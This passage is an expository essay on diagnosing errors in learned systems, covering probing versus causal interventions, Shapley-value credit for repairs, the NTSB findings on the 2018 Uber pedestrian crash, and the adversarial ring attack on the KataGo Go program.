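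Low probe accuracy can mislead too. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count shapes in simple images. They copied the internal activity for one shape in a two-shape image into the same place in a one-shape image. In the middle layers, this changed the network's count from 1 to 2, although a probe could not read the count accurately from such activity. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the activity had no effect.

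The difference between what probes can recover from a model and what affects its predictions also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could recover the relation between a concept and its parent category from all four models tested. In Qwen3 14B, however, changing the directions that carried this relation often had little effect on the words the model predicted.

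A probe sometimes finds the right answer inside a model that has just given a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that in one test a probe recovered the correct value in 73.9 per cent of the cases that a language model got wrong, compared with about 2 per cent expected from guessing. In those cases the value evidently survived to the final layer, which makes an inference error plausible. Stronger evidence would come from amplifying that information, or copying it from a successful run, and checking whether the answer improves.

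*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews such interventions as a remedy for the weakness of ordinary probes. However, *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reports earlier findings that an attempt to remove a property may leave traces that the model can still use, or may damage related properties. Remaining traces may lead a researcher to conclude wrongly that the property does not matter, while damage to other properties may lead to the opposite error.

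### Dividing an error between two causes

Several parts of a system are often at fault together. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses a program that captioned a photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake". Its visual detector reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The component that wrote the sentence then produced a phrase that was implausible even for the words it received, and no later component compensated for these mistakes.

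*On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) proposes finding the faults in a program made of several components by having people correct the output of individual components. The rest of the program then runs on the corrected output, which simulates a repair before anyone builds it. Some corrections make the final result worse, and some help only in combination with others, so the method tests corrections both separately and together.

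The same approach can be used for data and encoding. The following figures are invented. A classifier starts with an error rate of 20 per cent, and its engineers train three more versions:

| | Old encoding | New encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | 20% | 8% |
| More data | 19% | 3% |

More data alone gains 1 point and the new encoding alone gains 12, but together they gain 17, which is 4 more than the sum. The extra points arise because the new encoding lets the classifier learn from examples that were of little use before. Neither repair produces these points alone, so the credit each gets depends on which one the engineers count first.

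| Order of repairs | Gain from data | Gain from encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Data, then encoding | 1 | 16 |
| Encoding, then data | 5 | 12 |
| Average of the two orders | 3 | 14 |

Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. The values for the two repairs always add up to the joint gain and do not depend on an arbitrary choice of order, so they are useful for summarising how much each repair contributed once both are in place. They are a poor guide to what to do next, because engineers who can only add data will gain 1 point rather than the average of 3, and engineers who have already changed the encoding will gain 5 by adding data. To decide, engineers need the four error rates and the cost of each repair.

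The average also leaves the last 3 per cent of errors unexplained, and it is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. On a test of 1,000 cases, an error rate near 20 per cent has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the apparent gain from data alone could be due to chance. The number of versions to train doubles with each possible repair, so two repairs require four versions and ten would require 1,024.

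### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle under automated control struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), explains how the software represented the objects around the car and what it recorded in the last few seconds before the crash.

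The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, that goal was usually to continue along the lane. An object classed as "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either, but the software might predict a crossing from the person's speed if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

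| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
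| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman in plenty of time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it lost the record of her movement across the road. This was a representation error, because the system had obtained her earlier positions but its design gave it no way to carry them over.

The missing goal was also a representation error, and a lack of experience does not explain it. Uber's vehicle operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them to watch for this. But the engineers had not included such a crossing among the goals the software could assign.

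The cause of the changing classes is less clear. The classifier may have had too few examples of people pushing bicycles, which would be an acquisition error, or it may have represented them badly. The timeline does not show which explanation is right. Retraining the classifier with more such examples, and testing it on others, would have been a way to start finding out.

Other parts of the design made matters worse. When the software detected an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second to guard against false alarms. It also limited the increase in braking to 5 metres per second squared each second. At that rate, reaching its maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared would take 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left. If braking within these limits could not prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alert and slow the car gradually, leaving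 the rest to the operator. These were choices about how to act, and better knowledge of pedestrians would have helped only by letting the software detect the emergency sooner.

The operator was looking at a mobile phone. The NTSB named this distraction as the probable cause of the crash and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the impact. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture. The software errors therefore explain the automated system's failure but only partly explain the woman's death.

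Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its class changes and to include crossing anywhere among a pedestrian's possible goals. It also removed the one-second delay and let braking build up four times as fast. When Uber simulated the crash with a version from September 2018, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted her path and braked in time.

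Because this test changed several things at once, it measures only their joint effect, like the 17 points in the invented example. To find how much each change contributed, Uber would have had to simulate the crash with each change alone and in combination. Keeping the past positions might not have been enough, because when the old software kept the same class for a moment, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, it still predicted that the woman would travel along the left lane. But it had only a fraction of a second of history at those points, so a longer record might have changed the prediction.

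### Go programs and the ring attack

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human. It learned mainly by playing against itself, and combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In 2023, Tony Wang and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo in 97 per cent of games, although that opponent loses to human amateurs. It wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to prevent the capture.

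One suspected cause was KataGo's use of a convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Such a network could count the empty points next to a group by passing totals from stone to stone, but in a ring it might pass the totals all the way round and count the same points twice. The other suspected cause was training, because large rings are rare in ordinary games and a program that plays only itself may never learn to exploit them.

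*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested both explanations. KataGo's developer had already been starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from positions with rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original attack. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 65 per cent of games against the network from December 2023. After KataGo had trained on more attack positions, another attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the network from May 2024, even when KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move.

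KataGo then trained against the latest attacker for nine rounds, and in each round the attacker trained against the improved KataGo. The final version of KataGo won most games against every earlier attacker, but the last attacker still won 42 per cent of games when KataGo used 65,536 search steps. A separately trained attacker, which took less than 5 per cent of the computation used for the defence, won 81 per cent of games when KataGo used 512 steps, but only 4 per cent at 4,096. Both attackers still used rings, with differences in shape that people find minor. The extra training had taught KataGo to handle the rings it met, but not rings in general.

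To test whether the type of network caused the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that used a vision transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. The program learned by playing against itself and reached the level of top human players, but a retrained attacker beat it in 78 per cent of games. The weakness therefore does not require a convolutional network, though a convolutional network may make it worse. Tseng and colleagues suggest that self-play is a likely remaining cause, but they did not test a program trained in another way.

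Later work suggests that it may. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained a convolutional network and a mixed network of convolutional and transformer layers on the same million games between strong human players. Each network then played the original attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. The attacker beat the convolutional network in 70.4 per cent of games and the mixed one in 23.9 per cent. Since the data was the same, the change of network accounts for the difference.

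This is a weaker test of defence than it appears, because Ju and colleagues did not train a new attacker against the mixed network. Tseng and colleagues had found that defending against a fixed attack is relatively easy, but that the defence fails once the attacker adapts. The experiment also makes it harder to blame self-play, since the convolutional network had learned only from human games and still lost most of the time. It may have lost partly because it was weaker than KataGo, and human games may contain too few large rings for it to learn from.

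Ju and colleagues also used a probe to test for another long pattern, the ladder, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. The probe's predictions of whether the group would escape were 80 per cent accurate when based on the mixed network's internal activity, and 59 per cent accurate when based on the convolutional network's. This information is evidently easier to recover from the mixed network, but the result does not show that the network uses it to choose moves.

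Together, the experiments suggest that these programs form a poor internal representation of rings, and that both the network and the training affect how poor it is. None of them is the full four-way comparison from the invented example, which would require training both types of network with and without ring positions, then training a new attacker against each of the four.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

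In the Go experiments, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them. If KataGo cannot form a general concept of a ring, adding attacks one at a time takes a lot of computation to teach it a long list of special cases. In the Uber case, more recorded driving might have made the classes more stable, but the software would still have dropped an object's history whenever its class changed. Either repair could look successful on the cases that prompted it and delay the search for the real cause.

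The opposite mistake is to redesign a system when the fault is in its data. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (Raynal, Slangen and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical model whose error rate rises after someone replaces a sensor. The new sensor's readings are slightly off, and correcting them restores the old error rate without any change to the model. Because the errors look systematic, an engineer might instead blame the model's representation and redesign it, which would waste effort and might build the sensor's fault into the new system.

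Raynal and colleagues propose a procedure they call representational vigilance to prevent both mistakes. It distinguishes data insufficiency, where the available observations are not good enough to test the representation, from representation insufficiency, where they are good enough but the representation fails to capture an important pattern. Data insufficiency is not quite the same as an acquisition error, because a model may have had too few training examples even though its engineers have all the observations they need to diagnose it.

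Their other thought experiment shows how the procedure works. A classifier is right 95 per cent of the time but keeps failing on one small group of cases, even after retraining. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The labels for this group are less reliable.
- The group differs from the cases in the training data.
- The data omits a relevant circumstance.
- The learned representation merges cases that it should keep apart.

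The engineer keeps all four explanations open and looks for a test whose result would depend on which one is correct. In this case, that means checking the labels independently, measuring the omitted circumstance, and comparing the current representation with a richer one on the same cases. If the errors persist after the first two checks and only the richer representation removes them, a representation error becomes more likely. If no available test separates the explanations, the correct conclusion is that the cause is undetermined.

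Before concluding that a system needs a record of the past, the engineer also adds more information about the present and checks whether the past still improves the predictions. In the Uber crash, keeping an object's speed and direction when the software changed its class might have worked nearly as well as keeping all its earlier positions.

Raynal and colleagues have not yet tested the procedure on real systems, and they acknowledge that it may only rename established methods of checking models. They propose a blind comparison with standard tools on failures whose cause is already known, including some in which the representation is sound. The procedure would fail if it raised many more false alarms than those tools, or if its suggested tests distinguished between the explanations no better than a general request for more data.
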